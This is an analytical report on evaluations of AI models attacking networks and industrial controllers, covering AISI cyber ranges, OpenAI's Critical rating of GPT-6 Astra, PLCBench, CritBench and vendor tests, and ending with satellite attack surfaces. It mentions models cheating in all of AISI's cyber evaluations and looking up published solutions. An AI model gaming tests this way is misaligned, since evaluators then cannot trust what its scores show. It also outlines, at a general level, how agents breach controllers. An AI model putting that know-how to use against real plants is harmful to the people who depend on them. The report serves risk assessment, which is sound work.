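The early failures on Cooling Tower are weak evidence for the sceptics. The first checkpoint of Mythos Preview got stuck in the IT part of the range, so AISI warned that its failure did not necessarily show that it was bad at attacking industrial systems. GPT-5.5 also failed in the IT part. We can't tell from either failure whether the model lacked industrial knowledge.

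The newer checkpoint later got through the simulated control system in three of ten attempts. AISI did not report how many of the other seven ended in the IT part, before reaching the control system, so the model's success rate once it got there could be anywhere from 30% to 100%.

### Working back to a single step

The chain formula, in which a plan of n equally reliable steps succeeds with probability pⁿ, also works backwards. If a share s of attempts succeeds, the implied reliability of each step is

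p = s^(1/n)

The table applies this to Mythos Preview. The last column gives the values that fit a 95% confidence interval for the success rate. The interval is wide because each result comes from ten attempts.

| Checkpoint and range | Success rate | Implied reliability per step | Plausible values |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First, The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 96.3% | 91.9–98.7% |
| Newer, The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 98.4% | 95.9–99.6% |
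| Newer, Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | 84.2% | 68–94% |

By this measure, Cooling Tower was far harder per step. A model that succeeded at each step 84.2% of the time would complete a 32-step attack only about 0.4% of the time. But AISI decided what counted as a step, and each of the seven steps on Cooling Tower may involve more work than a typical step on The Last Ones. The figures also include every retry the agent made during an attempt, so they don't show how often it got a step right the first time.

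The formula assumes that all steps are equally hard. If each step had a 96.3% chance of success, the first checkpoint would have completed about 18 steps of The Last Ones on average, but it completed 22. Three attempts reached the end, so the seven failures must have averaged nearly 18 steps, whereas the formula predicts about 12. The model probably found the early steps easy and then got stuck at a few hard ones.

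Adding ten easy steps to an attack might barely lower the chance of success, while adding a single step that depends on a fact the model lacks could reduce it to zero. The per-step figures show how reliable a model must be on average, but they are not a sound basis for predicting its success at an attack of a different length or kind.

### The token budget

A model's success also depends on how many tokens it may read and write in total. AISI allowed up to 100 million per attempt on its ranges.

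*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compared five models on The Last Ones and found that three were still improving at a budget of 100 million tokens. The other two had levelled off, probably for opposite reasons. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest of the five, seems to have reached the limit of its ability at a low level. The newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview levelled off at a high average, though still below the maximum. In April, AISI had found that the first checkpoint was still improving at the token limit.

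On a separate set of 71 hacking puzzles, all ten models compared were still improving with a budget of 50 million tokens. That is 250 times the budget in the Evolve-CTF experiment on altered puzzles, where nearly all failures occurred because the model ran out of tokens. The puzzles and models differ, but this result makes it more likely that many of those failures were due to the token limit rather than a lack of skill.

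McFadyen and colleagues also distinguished two kinds of improvement. Newer models solved puzzles that older ones could not, and they were more consistent on the puzzles they could solve. Both gains were larger on hard puzzles. A test with a small budget can miss much of this improvement, because hard puzzles tend to take longer.

Failed attempts on an undefended range only use up tokens, so an attacker on a defended network would probably gain less from a large token budget than these experiments suggest.

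### Short tasks and doubling times

AISI measures the pace of progress with shorter tasks that each test a limited set of hacking skills. It estimates how long each task would take a human expert, using timed attempts by people for more than a third of the tasks and expert judgement for the rest. AISI then uses a model's results to calculate its time horizon, the length of task that it completes 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of 16 minutes when limited to 2.5 million tokens per task.

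In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon of the leading models was doubling every eight months, which implies growth of about 2.8 times a year. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimated doubling time to 4.7 months, which implies growth of nearly six times a year. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted. METR, a research nonprofit, had found a similar doubling time of 4.2 months for software tasks.

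AISI could not tell how far ahead of the trend the two models were because its test was too easy for them. The longest task would take an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks would take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and on the sixth once AISI removed the token limit.

Doubling times show how quickly a negative result can go out of date. AISI's April report recorded no successful attempts at Cooling Tower, but a newer version of the same model had completed it by mid-May. Doubling times cannot be used to predict when a model could damage a plant, because the tasks used to measure them contain no process engineering and a time horizon applies only to similar tasks.

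### Why OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra as Critical

OpenAI assesses its models' risks under its Preparedness Framework, and GPT-6 Astra is the first it has placed at the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives two conditions, either of which is enough:

- The model can find zero-days of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems and turn them into working attacks without human intervention.
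- Given only a general goal, the model can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish.

Most of OpenAI's published evidence concerns the first condition. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write working attacks for known flaws. OpenAI worried that the flaws might have been in the training data, so it built a new version from 20 serious flaws in a browser component, all disclosed between June and August 2026. Astra did much better on this version than OpenAI's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol, with far fewer tokens, and used two previously unreported flaws.

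A company blog post, noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that Astra scored 39% on the new version. Contamination may explain some of the drop from 100%, but the new flaws may also have been harder to exploit. The perfect score could reflect a mixture of skill and memory, but the lower score is still evidence of skill on fairly recent flaws.

OpenAI also asked experts to test Astra on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Astra found previously unknown flaws in both. In the browser, it combined them into an attack that took over part of the underlying computer, and in the operating system, it went from an ordinary user account to full control. Irregular, a security company that worked with OpenAI on the evaluation, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges based on real systems, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

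This is good evidence that Astra can find and exploit new flaws, but OpenAI still had to use judgement in assigning the designation. The condition refers to "many" hardened critical systems, while OpenAI described successful expert tests on one browser and one operating system. The company also decides for itself whether a model has crossed its threshold. A high rating makes the model look impressive, but it also gave OpenAI a reason to delay parts of the release and restrict access to the most advanced hacking capabilities, so pure self-promotion is an unlikely explanation.

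Nothing in the published basis involves industrial equipment. The Critical level describes a model's ability to break into well-protected computers. That ability would help an attacker reach a plant, but the attacker would still need to know how to damage it.

### Zero Energy, a hardened network without a planted route

AISI later provided evidence on the second condition. It spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company that does sensitive commercial research, and expected no model released in 2026 to solve it. The US security company SpecterOps helped build the simulation, and the UK National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its design. The network has separate corporate, management and research domains, and protections such as encrypted or signed internal traffic and automated security software. The goal was to obtain the password data of an administrator in the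 research domain, and AISI did not plant a route to it.

Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reported in December 2026 that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that it finished, and an infrastructure fault cut short its twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Twelve successes do not guarantee perfect reliability, since a model with a true success rate of 78% would get the same result about one time in twenty, but they are a large advance on 6 of 10 on an easier range.

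GPT-6.2 Astra typically took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026). GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest attempt took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

How the models succeeded matters more to the sceptical argument than how quickly they did it. AISI gave them the goal without hints or internet access, and there was no intended solution for them to remember. They formed hypotheses about the protected services, tested them with experiments, combined findings from different systems, and built or repaired tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges. It closely resembles the guessing and testing that an unfamiliar system requires, and the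 models did it well enough to succeed every time.

The models drew on knowledge of network protocols, operating systems and cryptography, all of which have a large public literature. They seem to have combined this general knowledge from training with what they observed on the network. They may therefore depend heavily on training data, but that dependence did not prevent them from working out an attack on a network they had never seen.

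The test was easier than AISI had intended. A misconfigured router let the models reach protected internal systems without first taking over machines on the edge of the network, though they still had no login details. The result therefore applies to an attacker who is already inside the network. AISI plans to test both outside and inside starting points in the next version.

The models also ran without their usual safeguards, and one important Windows protection was off because it worked poorly in the simulation. Nobody watched the alerts or responded to them. The network was small, with no cloud services, real users or neglected old systems. Some of these differences make the range easier to attack than a real company's network, and others make it harder. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, thinks the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according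 to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*.

AISI calls the findings "a floor, not a ceiling", quoted in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). That is reasonable for the models' skill in this setting, because a better scaffold or a larger budget might improve the results. But Haigh said the test provided no evidence that the models would do at least as well against a company with a good security team, though he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some UK company networks on their own.

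CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*, a Romanian news report, says that both Astra models' behaviour in the test supports OpenAI's view that they meet the Critical threshold. The support is strongest for the part of the second condition about carrying out new attacks with only a general goal, and weaker for the part about carrying them out from start to finish, because the models began inside the network.

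Safeguards and restricted access currently limit who can use such models for attacks. They offer less protection once there is a comparable open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. In July 2026 AISI found that leading open-weight models performed about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Haigh expects open models to reach Astra's level in 2027.

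### Ranges with active defenders

Zero Energy had automated protection, but no person or agent responded to an intrusion. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) added agents that defended the network while another agent attacked it. The paper appeared in April, so it does not cover the Astra models.

The attacker first worked alone. On Hack The Box, a commercial training platform, it collected all five hidden strings in one laboratory within 77 minutes and 52% of those in a larger laboratory with 15 machines. It collected 67 of 164 strings (41%) across eight networks from MHBench, a research platform. On more elaborate exercises from CYBER RANGES, a company that trains governments and armed forces, it took full control of every network domain.

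They then tried three kinds of defence: one agent at a point the attacker would have to pass, a separate agent on each machine, and a single agent with full control of all the machines. The defenders fixed weaknesses, watched for intrusions and responded to them. The table shows the attacker's results with and without a defender. The MHBench rows use the defence that worked best, and the last row's figure is calculated from a reported fall of 45%.

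| Exercise | No defender | With defending agents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MHBench, 6 machines | All hidden strings | None |
| MHBench, 30 machines | All hidden strings | None |
| Military intelligence exercise | 16 machines taken over | None |
| Company exercise | 11 of 13 machines taken over | About 6 of 13 |

In the company exercise, the defender also slowed the attacker to a third of its earlier speed. This is the clearest evidence that success on an undefended range can greatly overstate the danger to a defended network. But the defenders had advantages that a real security team may lack, such as immediate authority to change machines, and in one set-up they controlled the entire network. Each MHBench session lasted an hour, so a defence that only delayed the attacker could appear to have stopped it.

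Most of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, a security company, and some of the others work for CYBER RANGES. They also saw agents retrieve published solutions, so success on the public exercises may come from looking up answers as well as from memory or deduction. In July 2026, AISI reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so some successes on its ranges may not show the skills it meant to test.

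Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues expect defence to keep up with attack because both sides can use the same improvements in models, but the company exercise shows why this is not automatic. When the smaller model alias2-mini defended the network, it noticed the attacker ten times faster than Claude Opus 4.6 had. Yet it failed to replace stolen credentials and locked itself out, and the attacker took over 11 of 13 machines, the same number as with no defender.

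A defender that makes such a mistake in an office may lose the company a day's work. In a plant, locking operators out of a controller could itself be dangerous, so operators have good reason not to give an agent that much control. Attackers who want a particular physical effect face a related difficulty. According to The Decoder, the security firm XBOW rated Mythos Preview "Mediocre" at judging whether commands were safe and described its judgement as "Technically right, practically wrong".

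## Tests on industrial control equipment

An attacker who reaches a plant's control network still has to make the machinery do something harmful. A controller can accept a change and overwrite it a moment later, or the change may affect nothing important. *PLCBench*, published in August 2026, tests how far agents get from this point. An agent starts with a network connection to a PLC, whereas on AISI's Cooling Tower range it has to get through ordinary IT before it reaches the control system.

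### Real controllers and simulated processes

Researchers at Zhejiang University and two other universities connected commercial PLCs from Siemens, Schneider, Beckhoff and Mitsubishi to simulated processes so they could attack the controllers without damaging a plant. Each controller ran a working control program on its normal software, while another computer calculated how a tank or heater would respond and sent back sensor readings ten times a second.

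The tests used four processes. In the simplest, the agent had to overfill a tank. In the other three, it had to overheat a heating process, make a tank both too full and too hot, or overfill one of four connected tanks while keeping another about half full. Each of five models attempted every combination of controller and process three times, for a total of 240 runs.

The agent was told the controller's network address, what the process was and what harmful state to bring about, and it could see some readings from the process. It also had a programming environment with public software for several industrial protocols, the rules such devices use to exchange messages. It was not told which protocol the controller used, where the controller stored its values or what the control program did, and it had no internet connection. Each run ended after an hour or 100 actions, unless the agent stopped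 sooner.

The researchers instructed the agent to change one thing at a time and check how the process responded. They therefore supplied the method of guessing and testing, but the agent had to come up with the guesses.

Before testing the models, the researchers also ran every combination for an hour without an agent to check that nothing would go wrong by itself. None came close enough to the harmful state to set off a warning. They then used a script written with full knowledge of the set-up to show that the harmful state could be reached. Unlike *The Illusion of Thinking*, PLCBench therefore set no impossible tasks. Scores came from recordings of the network traffic and the process, so an agent could not pass by claiming success.

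### Where the runs stopped

| Stage | Runs that reached it | Runs lost since the previous stage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Start, with network access | 240 | – |
| Found the controller's control service | 191 | 49 |
| Read data from the controller | 142 | 49 |
| Changed any value | 141 | 1 |
| Changed a value that the process depends on | 137 | 4 |
| Disturbed the process for 5 seconds | 115 | 22 |
| Sustained the harmful state for 30 seconds | 75 | 40 |

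In 98 runs, the agent never managed to read from the controller. In another 62, it changed a relevant value but could not keep the process in the harmful state. The researchers describe two corresponding barriers, an unfamiliar interface and a controller that counteracts the attacker's changes.

Hardly any runs failed between these barriers, but this is weak evidence about real plants because the researchers had deliberately left the controllers open to changes. An operator who restricts which values a connection can change would add a third barrier, which PLCBench did not test.

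Thirty seconds is long enough to show that the automatic controls did not correct the problem immediately. It is not evidence of damage, because the simulation does not model broken equipment and included no operator who could notice and intervene.

The overall success rate of 31% hides a large difference between models.

| Model | Successful runs, out of 48 | Combinations solved at least once, out of 16 | Combinations solved all three times |
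| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 38 | 16 | 9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 15 | 10 | 1 |
| Kimi K2.7 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 8 | 5 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 5 | 3 | 0 |

GPT-5.5 accounts for half of the successes. The other four models together succeeded in 37 of 192 runs, or 19%. A refusal counted as a failure, so a model's safeguards may have lowered its score. However, many failed runs used up their full allowance of actions or time, which a refusal would not do.

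More actions might have produced more successes. GPT-5.5 had succeeded in 28 runs by the 50th action and in 38 by the 100th. Some of the failed runs may therefore reflect the limit on actions as much as the model's ability, as with the hacking puzzles that models failed because they ran out of tokens.

GPT-5.5 solved all 16 combinations at least once but only nine of them every time. Its failures were therefore mostly what *Beyond Exponential Decay* calls idiosyncratic, meaning that a repeat could succeed where an earlier run had failed. The researchers reset the controller and the process after each run, but a real attacker might not get another try, because a plant's staff would probably investigate after the first disturbance.

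### The unfamiliar interface

Nearly all the failures to read data happened on two of the four controllers.

| Controller | Found the control service, out of 60 | Read data, out of 60 | GPT-5.5 sustained the harm, out of 12 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Siemens | 60 | 60 | 12 |
| Schneider | 59 | 58 | 11 |
| Beckhoff | 60 | 12 | 9 |
| Mitsubishi | 12 | 12 | 6 |

On the Beckhoff controller, every agent found the control service, but only one in five got any data out of it. Most of the rest kept trying until they ran out of actions. On the Mitsubishi controller, most agents never found the service, but every agent that found it could read from it.

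Only GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash read data from either of these controllers. Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.7 failed in all 72 of their runs on them. This looks like a systematic failure that more attempts would not fix.

One possible explanation is that the models' training data contained less about these controllers. Schneider's controller used Modbus, an openly published protocol that many manufacturers use. Researchers have published work on Siemens controllers since Stuxnet attacked them. If there is less public material on the other two, the results would fit the sceptical argument that models succeed only where their training data is rich.

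PLCBench cannot confirm this, because it tested each protocol on only one controller. The controller's own software, its rules for opening a connection and the quality of the public software for communicating with it all varied with the protocol, and any of them could have caused the trouble. The researchers therefore limit their conclusion to the set-ups they tested. No one outside the developers can check how much the models' training data included about each controller.

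The failures on the two difficult controllers also look different. A model that had read little about the Mitsubishi protocol should have struggled to use it, yet every agent that found the service read from it. Missing knowledge is a better explanation for the Beckhoff results, but a connection procedure that gives few clues about what went wrong could also explain them, even if that procedure is well documented.

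The researchers also replaced the four interfaces with a single one. In 60 further runs, the models attacked the same processes through a software controller that used Modbus. They made a change that mattered to the process in all 60 runs, compared with 57% of runs on the physical controllers. So the original interfaces were clearly the obstacle in the earlier runs that failed. But the shared interface was both simpler and more familiar, so the comparison doesn't show whether simplicity or familiarity made the difference.

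A better test would rerun the agents with the manuals for the Beckhoff and Mitsubishi controllers. If scarce documentation limits the agents, their success rate should jump, as it did when the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* were given the missing biology information. An attacker could do the same, since manufacturers' manuals are often easy to find.

Even if missing documentation fully explains why the two controllers were difficult, GPT-5.5, the strongest model, still read data from them in 16 of 24 runs. It had no manual or search engine, so it had to work out from each controller's responses what the device was and how to communicate with it.

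PLCBench concludes that unfamiliar protocols and scarce knowledge of the target are "eroding friction" rather than lasting protection. This seems fair for GPT-5.5, but the interface completely blocked the three models that failed all 72 runs. "Eroding" is also partly a forecast, because the study compares different developers' models at one time rather than successive models from the same developer.

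### Controlling a process that resists

An agent that can change values still has to overcome the control program, which continually adjusts the process back toward normal. The programs also included protective rules. For example, if the temperature rose too far, the controller cut the heat and turned on cooling, so an agent that overshot the limit could lose the state it was trying to hold.

The table counts only runs in which the agent had changed a relevant value.

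| Process | Relevant value changed | Harm sustained | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One tank, too full | 34 | 25 | 74% |
| Heating, too hot | 36 | 20 | 56% |
| One tank, too full and too hot | 34 | 19 | 56% |
| Four connected tanks | 33 | 11 | 33% |

In the four-tank process, agents often failed to cause any disturbance, because water pumped into one tank also flows to others and the agents had to get two levels right at once. In the two processes with heating, 65 of 70 runs disturbed the process, but only 39 kept it in the harmful state. Disturbing a process was much easier than holding it in a chosen state, which agrees with Assante and Lee's view that interruption is easier than manipulation.

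The models differed even more at this barrier than at the interface. GPT-5.5 sustained the harm in 38 of the 40 runs in which it changed a relevant value, while the other models did so in 37 of 97. DeepSeek V4 Pro disturbed the process in 20 of 23 runs but sustained the harm in only five.

Eight of GPT-5.5's ten failures happened at the interface and only two in controlling the process. This is surprising because specialists usually describe process knowledge as the hardest part of an attack. GPT-5.5 either already understood the simulated machinery or learned enough by experimenting on it, typically within about 40 actions.

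The processes were simple, though, and the models' training data very likely included descriptions of the systems they were based on. The four-tank process is a version of a laboratory exercise published in 2000, and the single tank is modelled on part of a well-known water-treatment testbed. Familiarity can't have been enough, since the four-tank process was the hardest, and an agent still had to discover how this particular controller represented it. But the results don't show how GPT-5.5 would cope with a chemical plant with hundreds of interacting controls and no textbook description.

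The researchers also chose set-ups in which the harm was possible, with protective rules that reacted to extreme values but left some dangerous states uncovered. A plant may have a separate safety system that no one can alter through the controller. If that system covers the dangerous states, even a skilful agent may be unable to cause the harm. The researchers recommend such independent protection, along with limits on who can connect to controllers and which values they may change. They did not test whether any of these defences would have stopped the agents.

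### More information about the process

An agent can correct a bad guess only if it can see the result. To measure how much this matters, the researchers repeated 90 runs with more detailed readings. The runs covered the three harder processes on the Siemens and Schneider controllers, where the interface was not a problem. The agents could now see intermediate physical values, the state of the control loop and a summary of recent changes. They still had no information about the control program or where the controller stored its values.

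The number of runs that sustained the harm rose from 38 to 57. Among runs that changed a relevant value, the success rate rose from 44.2% to 64.0%. The researchers call this an association. An increase of 19 successes in 90 matched runs is probably not due to chance alone, but repeated runs by the same model on the same set-up aren't independent, and the experiment covered only two controllers.

The models had not changed, so the improvement came entirely from information given in context. This counts against the argument that training data fixes what a model can do. The models needed enough general knowledge to interpret the extra readings, but the readings described a process running at that moment and could not have been in the training data.

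Operators need detailed monitoring data, but an intruder who can both read that data and change values gains more than one who can only change values. PLCBench therefore suggests that access to detailed readings should not automatically include permission to alter the process.

### Knowing the standard and operating the device

Many modern electrical substations follow IEC 61850, an international standard for how their protective and control devices describe themselves and communicate. *CritBench* (Keppler, Gstür and Hagenmeyer, 2026) tested language models on 81 tasks based on this standard. In 30 tasks, the models answered questions about configuration files, and in another 30 they examined recorded network traffic. The remaining 21 required them to interact with a running device, simulated in software, for instance to change the state of a circuit breaker.

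Five models attempted the tasks, first with ordinary command-line tools and then with CritLayer, a set of tools made for substation protocols. The table compares their scores on configuration files with those on live devices.

| Model | Configuration files, ordinary tools | Live devices, ordinary tools | Live devices, specialised tools |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.1 | 95.7% | 60.1% | 98.1% |
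| MiniMax M2.5 | 86.4% | 31.2% | 82.6% |
| Qwen3.5 | 80.5% | 25.5% | 82.4% |
| GPT-5 mini | 78.3% | 48.3% | 76.6% |
| GPT-5 nano | 46.7% | 39.9% | 57.2% |

The models knew the standard's vocabulary and could navigate its files. GPT-5.1, Qwen3.5 and GPT-5 mini scored close to 100% on simple inventory questions, such as how many devices a substation has. On live devices, they often tried to change read-only values, misread numerical codes, or repeated themselves when the device gave an unfamiliar response or none.

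The same models that could explain the standard failed to operate a device that followed it, which counts against the idea that documentation alone determines what a model can do. They knew the terms but had little practice using them when something unexpected happened.

Keppler and colleagues attribute the failures to weak sequential reasoning and poor tracking of a changing system, but many probably came from a less fundamental problem, difficulty communicating with the device. CritLayer composes protocol messages correctly and returns the device's answers in a readable form, but the model still has to decide what to do. With such specialised tools, GPT-5.1's score rose from 60% to 98%, and the scores of two open-weight models more than doubled. The tools should have helped only a little if planning had been the main problem. Clearer answers would also make it easier to remember what had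 happened, so some of the gain may have come from better tracking.

GPT-5 nano, the smallest model, still failed four live tasks in ten with the specialised tools. Good tools cannot make up for everything.

The high scores do not show that GPT-5.1 could cause a blackout. CritBench has no simulated grid and checks whether a value on a device has changed, so success on a live task corresponds roughly to the stage in PLCBench at which the agent has changed a relevant value. Almost half of the PLCBench runs that reached that stage failed later. The imitation devices also lack the quirks of real manufacturers' software, and the Beckhoff and Mitsubishi results show that these quirks can matter a lot.

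However, CritBench's runs were short. GPT-5.1 typically used 17,400 tokens and 25 seconds per task, which cost about three cents, whereas AISI allowed thousands of times as many tokens on its ranges. CritBench also tested older models than PLCBench did. A newer model with more time might need the special tools less, or could write its own, as the Astra models did on AISI's Zero Energy range.

### Attack plans in Frenos's tests

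Security companies have run their own tests on industrial systems. Their results tend to attract more attention than academic ones, and the companies usually sell protection against the danger they describe. For example, Frenos sells a platform that simulates attacks on operational technology (OT), according to CIO Influence's *Frenos Launches Industry’s First IT/OT Cybersecurity Intelligence Catalog*.

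Frenos tested ten models on planning attacks against systems such as water treatment and electricity distribution. Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts* breaks the 16,980 tests down into 13,884 individual decisions, 2,520 attempts at a complete plan and 576 simulated runs. The 90% in the headline comes only from the attempts at a complete plan.

News reports disagree about which models succeeded in about 90% of attempts. Infobae's *Una investigación advierte que la IA puede planear ataques contra redes eléctricas* (2026) reports that three models did, but that the three most advanced models scored only 17.9% to 31.9%. This would put them among the worst at planning attacks. Yeni Şafak reports scores of 89.5% to 92.9% for the top three commercial models and leaves out the lower group.

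The fuller breakdown in Key4biz's *L’AI pronta ad elaborare piani di attacco a reti elettriche e idriche* resolves the contradiction. Frenos tested six leading models. Three scored 92.9%, 91.9% and 89.5%, and the other three scored 31.9%, 18.8% and 17.9%. It also tested four open-weight models. The best foreign one scored 36.2%, and the better of the two American ones scored 5.2%. Infobae seems to have treated the three lower-scoring leading models as the whole group.

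Frenos has not named the leading models, so the gap of nearly 60 points between them is hard to interpret. Some may have been much worse at planning, or may have refused to plan an attack. Yeni Şafak links the difference between commercial and open-weight models to gaps in their safeguards. But weaker safeguards should make a model more willing to help, and the open-weight models scored lower than the best commercial ones.

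Frenos gave the models the facts that an attacker would have to discover. It described the target, the access they already had, the available actions and the goal, and the models had to arrange the actions in an order that would work. This is mostly deduction, with little of the guessing that an unfamiliar plant requires. A high score is evidence that some models can build a coherent chain of steps from supplied facts, contrary to the strongest form of the sceptical argument. It is much weaker evidence that they could have found those facts.

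Some plans left out necessary steps or assumed access that the attacker did not have. Such mistakes have little consequence in a written plan, but on a live system the attacker would discover them only when something failed. Frenos stressed that the study did not show models choosing targets or carrying out attacks without human direction.

Frenos also distinguished between coverage, the share of attack routes that a model found at least once, and consistency, the share of attempts that succeeded. A model that found each route once in ten attempts would have full coverage but only 10% consistency. Coverage may matter more in planning than in a live attack, because someone can generate many plans in private and keep the best. But a novice might not recognise which plan is best.

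### One exploit, with an expert beside the model

Forescout, another security company, tested a narrower skill on real hardware. It asked Claude to adapt an existing, working exploit for one PLC made by the German company WAGO to a similar PLC. Forescout gave Claude the original exploit, the second PLC's internal software and the PLC itself, but no source code.

Claude confirmed fairly quickly that the second controller had the same flaw, and crashed it. Gaining control of it took much longer. Claude followed false leads and analysed irrelevant parts of the software, and several sessions ran out of context before it had found the problem. The researchers switched to a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, pointed it to the relevant part of the software and helped it interpret the code. Once it had identified why its attempts were failing, it produced two working demonstrations within 12 minutes.

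The last stage of this work took eight and a half hours and cost $535.74. Forescout concedes that the same researcher might have done the job faster and more cheaply alone. Daniel dos Santos, the company's head of research, told Cybersecurity Dive that the model needed the researcher's help "to focus on what to exploit and how".

The experiment is therefore good evidence that a model can assist an expert, but not that it can replace one. It also covered only one exploit on one device, and used a model that performed much worse than Mythos Preview at turning flaws into attacks. Forescout has a commercial reason to stress the threat, so its account of the difficulties is more credible.

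The main obstacle seems to have been poor feedback. A crashed controller gives little indication of why it crashed, and Forescout thinks tools for inspecting its memory would have helped. Similarly, PLCBench found that agents did better when they could see more of what was happening in the industrial process.

When the researchers then asked Claude to turn the exploit into a more capable implant, one of its attempts permanently disabled the controller. That would be a failure for an attacker who wanted lasting, hidden control, but it might be enough for one who only wanted to stop a machine. A model can destroy equipment by mistake, and tests that count only the intended outcome as success miss this danger.

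### A complete route through a test plant

Booz Allen, a US government contractor, ran the most ambitious company test. According to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set*, the company built a mock factory in its laboratory with hundreds of IT and OT devices, real controllers, a motor drive and a robotic arm, separated into zones like those of a working plant. The models achieved all eight goals Booz Allen set. For the last goal, a model found the robotic arm, took administrative control of it and moved it.

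Booz Allen told the models only the networks' boundaries and gave them no engineering documents. In one run, a model went from breaking through the outer defences to acting inside the control zone in just over 16 minutes.

Two episodes are directly relevant to the sceptical argument. In one, a model noticed odd traffic from a protective relay (a device that cuts the power when it detects a fault), recognised that the relay was important for safety and worked out a possible way to take control of it. In the other, a model altered the wrong copy of an operator's screen and saw that the display had not changed. It looked for the reason, found the right copy and took over the control-room display. Agents need this kind of guessing and testing in an unfamiliar plant.

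The models mostly used the devices' own protocols and default passwords, as a skilled engineer could have done, and did not need new techniques. In a single run, they combined work that used to take several specialists days. Dragos drew a similar conclusion from a real intrusion at a Mexican water utility. Default passwords make a plant much easier to attack, so the test is most informative about plants that still use them.

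The result of eight out of eight means only that the models reached every goal at least once, not that they succeeded on every attempt. Help Net Security's account doesn't include the models' names or the number of failed attempts. In PLCBench, GPT-5.5 solved all 16 combinations but still failed in a fifth of its runs. Even in the runs that Booz Allen describes, one controller at first rejected a command to stop, and a local setting once prevented a model from starting a motor.

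Booz Allen also sells defences against AI attackers, so it benefits from dramatic results. Its test still deserves consideration, but this conflict of interest is a reason to want the failures published too. The company did report a result that complicated its message in a separate comparison of 18 models on corporate networks. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 13 points and Claude Mythos 80, but The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* describes how inexpensive software around the weaker model upset the ranking. As with CritBench's specialised tools, a model's score without added software can be a poor guide to what an attacker could do with the model.

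In the factory test, the models had to get a person's approval before any physical action, so the test doesn't show how they would have behaved without it. If the person approved every request, the models came close to acting alone, but if the person rejected some, a human supplied part of the judgement about what was safe or useful. PLCBench had no such check, and its agents acted on their own until each run ended, but its tanks and heaters were simulated.

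## Satellites: what is known and what has not been tested

A satellite runs on control loops, like a water plant, but its operators can reach it only by radio. They send it commands, and it sends back telemetry, a stream of readings such as its battery charge, temperature and the direction it is facing.

### The parts of a space system

Kaspersky ICS CERT's *Space systems as targets and tools for cyberattacks* (2026) divides a space system into three segments:

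- The space segment is the spacecraft in orbit.
- The ground segment is the network of stations that control the spacecraft, including the mission-control centre where operators work.
- The user segment is the customers' equipment, such as satellite modems, television dishes and GPS receivers.

Radio links connect the three segments, and *Towards Principled Analysis and Mitigation of Space Cyber Risks* (2025) counts the links as a separate segment. *Space Threat Landscape* (2025), from the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, instead adds the people who build and run the system. To stop a service, an attacker needs to break only one of these parts, not necessarily the satellite.

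The best-known attack on a satellite service disabled modems on the ground. Just before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Russian hackers cut off Ukrainian customers of Viasat, an American satellite internet company, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Not Just Spies and Saboteurs*. ENISA reports that the attack shut down tens of thousands of modems across Europe and disrupted emergency services. A customer with a dead modem has no connection, even if the satellite is working.

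### Why attackers start on the ground

To command a satellite directly, an attacker needs a suitable transmitter and antenna, the right frequency and a command that the satellite will accept. The satellite's operators already have all of these, so it is usually easier to break into their computers. *Securing the Final Frontier* (2025), a review by the law firm Mayer Brown, notes that operators manage satellites remotely, often through scattered ground stations and contractors, and that each of these channels leaves them persistently exposed. Kratos' *Threat Briefing Year in Review 2026 Space Threat Assessment* (2026) lists office networks, stolen login details, cloud services and suppliers as further ways in.

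A breach can be disruptive even if it never reaches a spacecraft. In March 2025, Poland's space agency disconnected its network from the internet to contain an intrusion and took three days to fully restore operations, according to the World Economic Forum's *Securing space tech* (2025).

Attackers also interfere with radio links. Jamming, which drowns out a signal with noise, is common, but it only blocks a service without giving the attacker control of the spacecraft. *Space Cybersecurity Testbed* (2025) describes a 2008 case in which someone interfered with communications with NASA's Terra satellite for two minutes in June and nine minutes in October. It then lays out how an attacker might take full control of such a satellite. That scenario still begins with a deceptive message that gets the attacker onto a computer linked to the satellite, and data from that computer helps the attacker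 find a flaw in the flight software.

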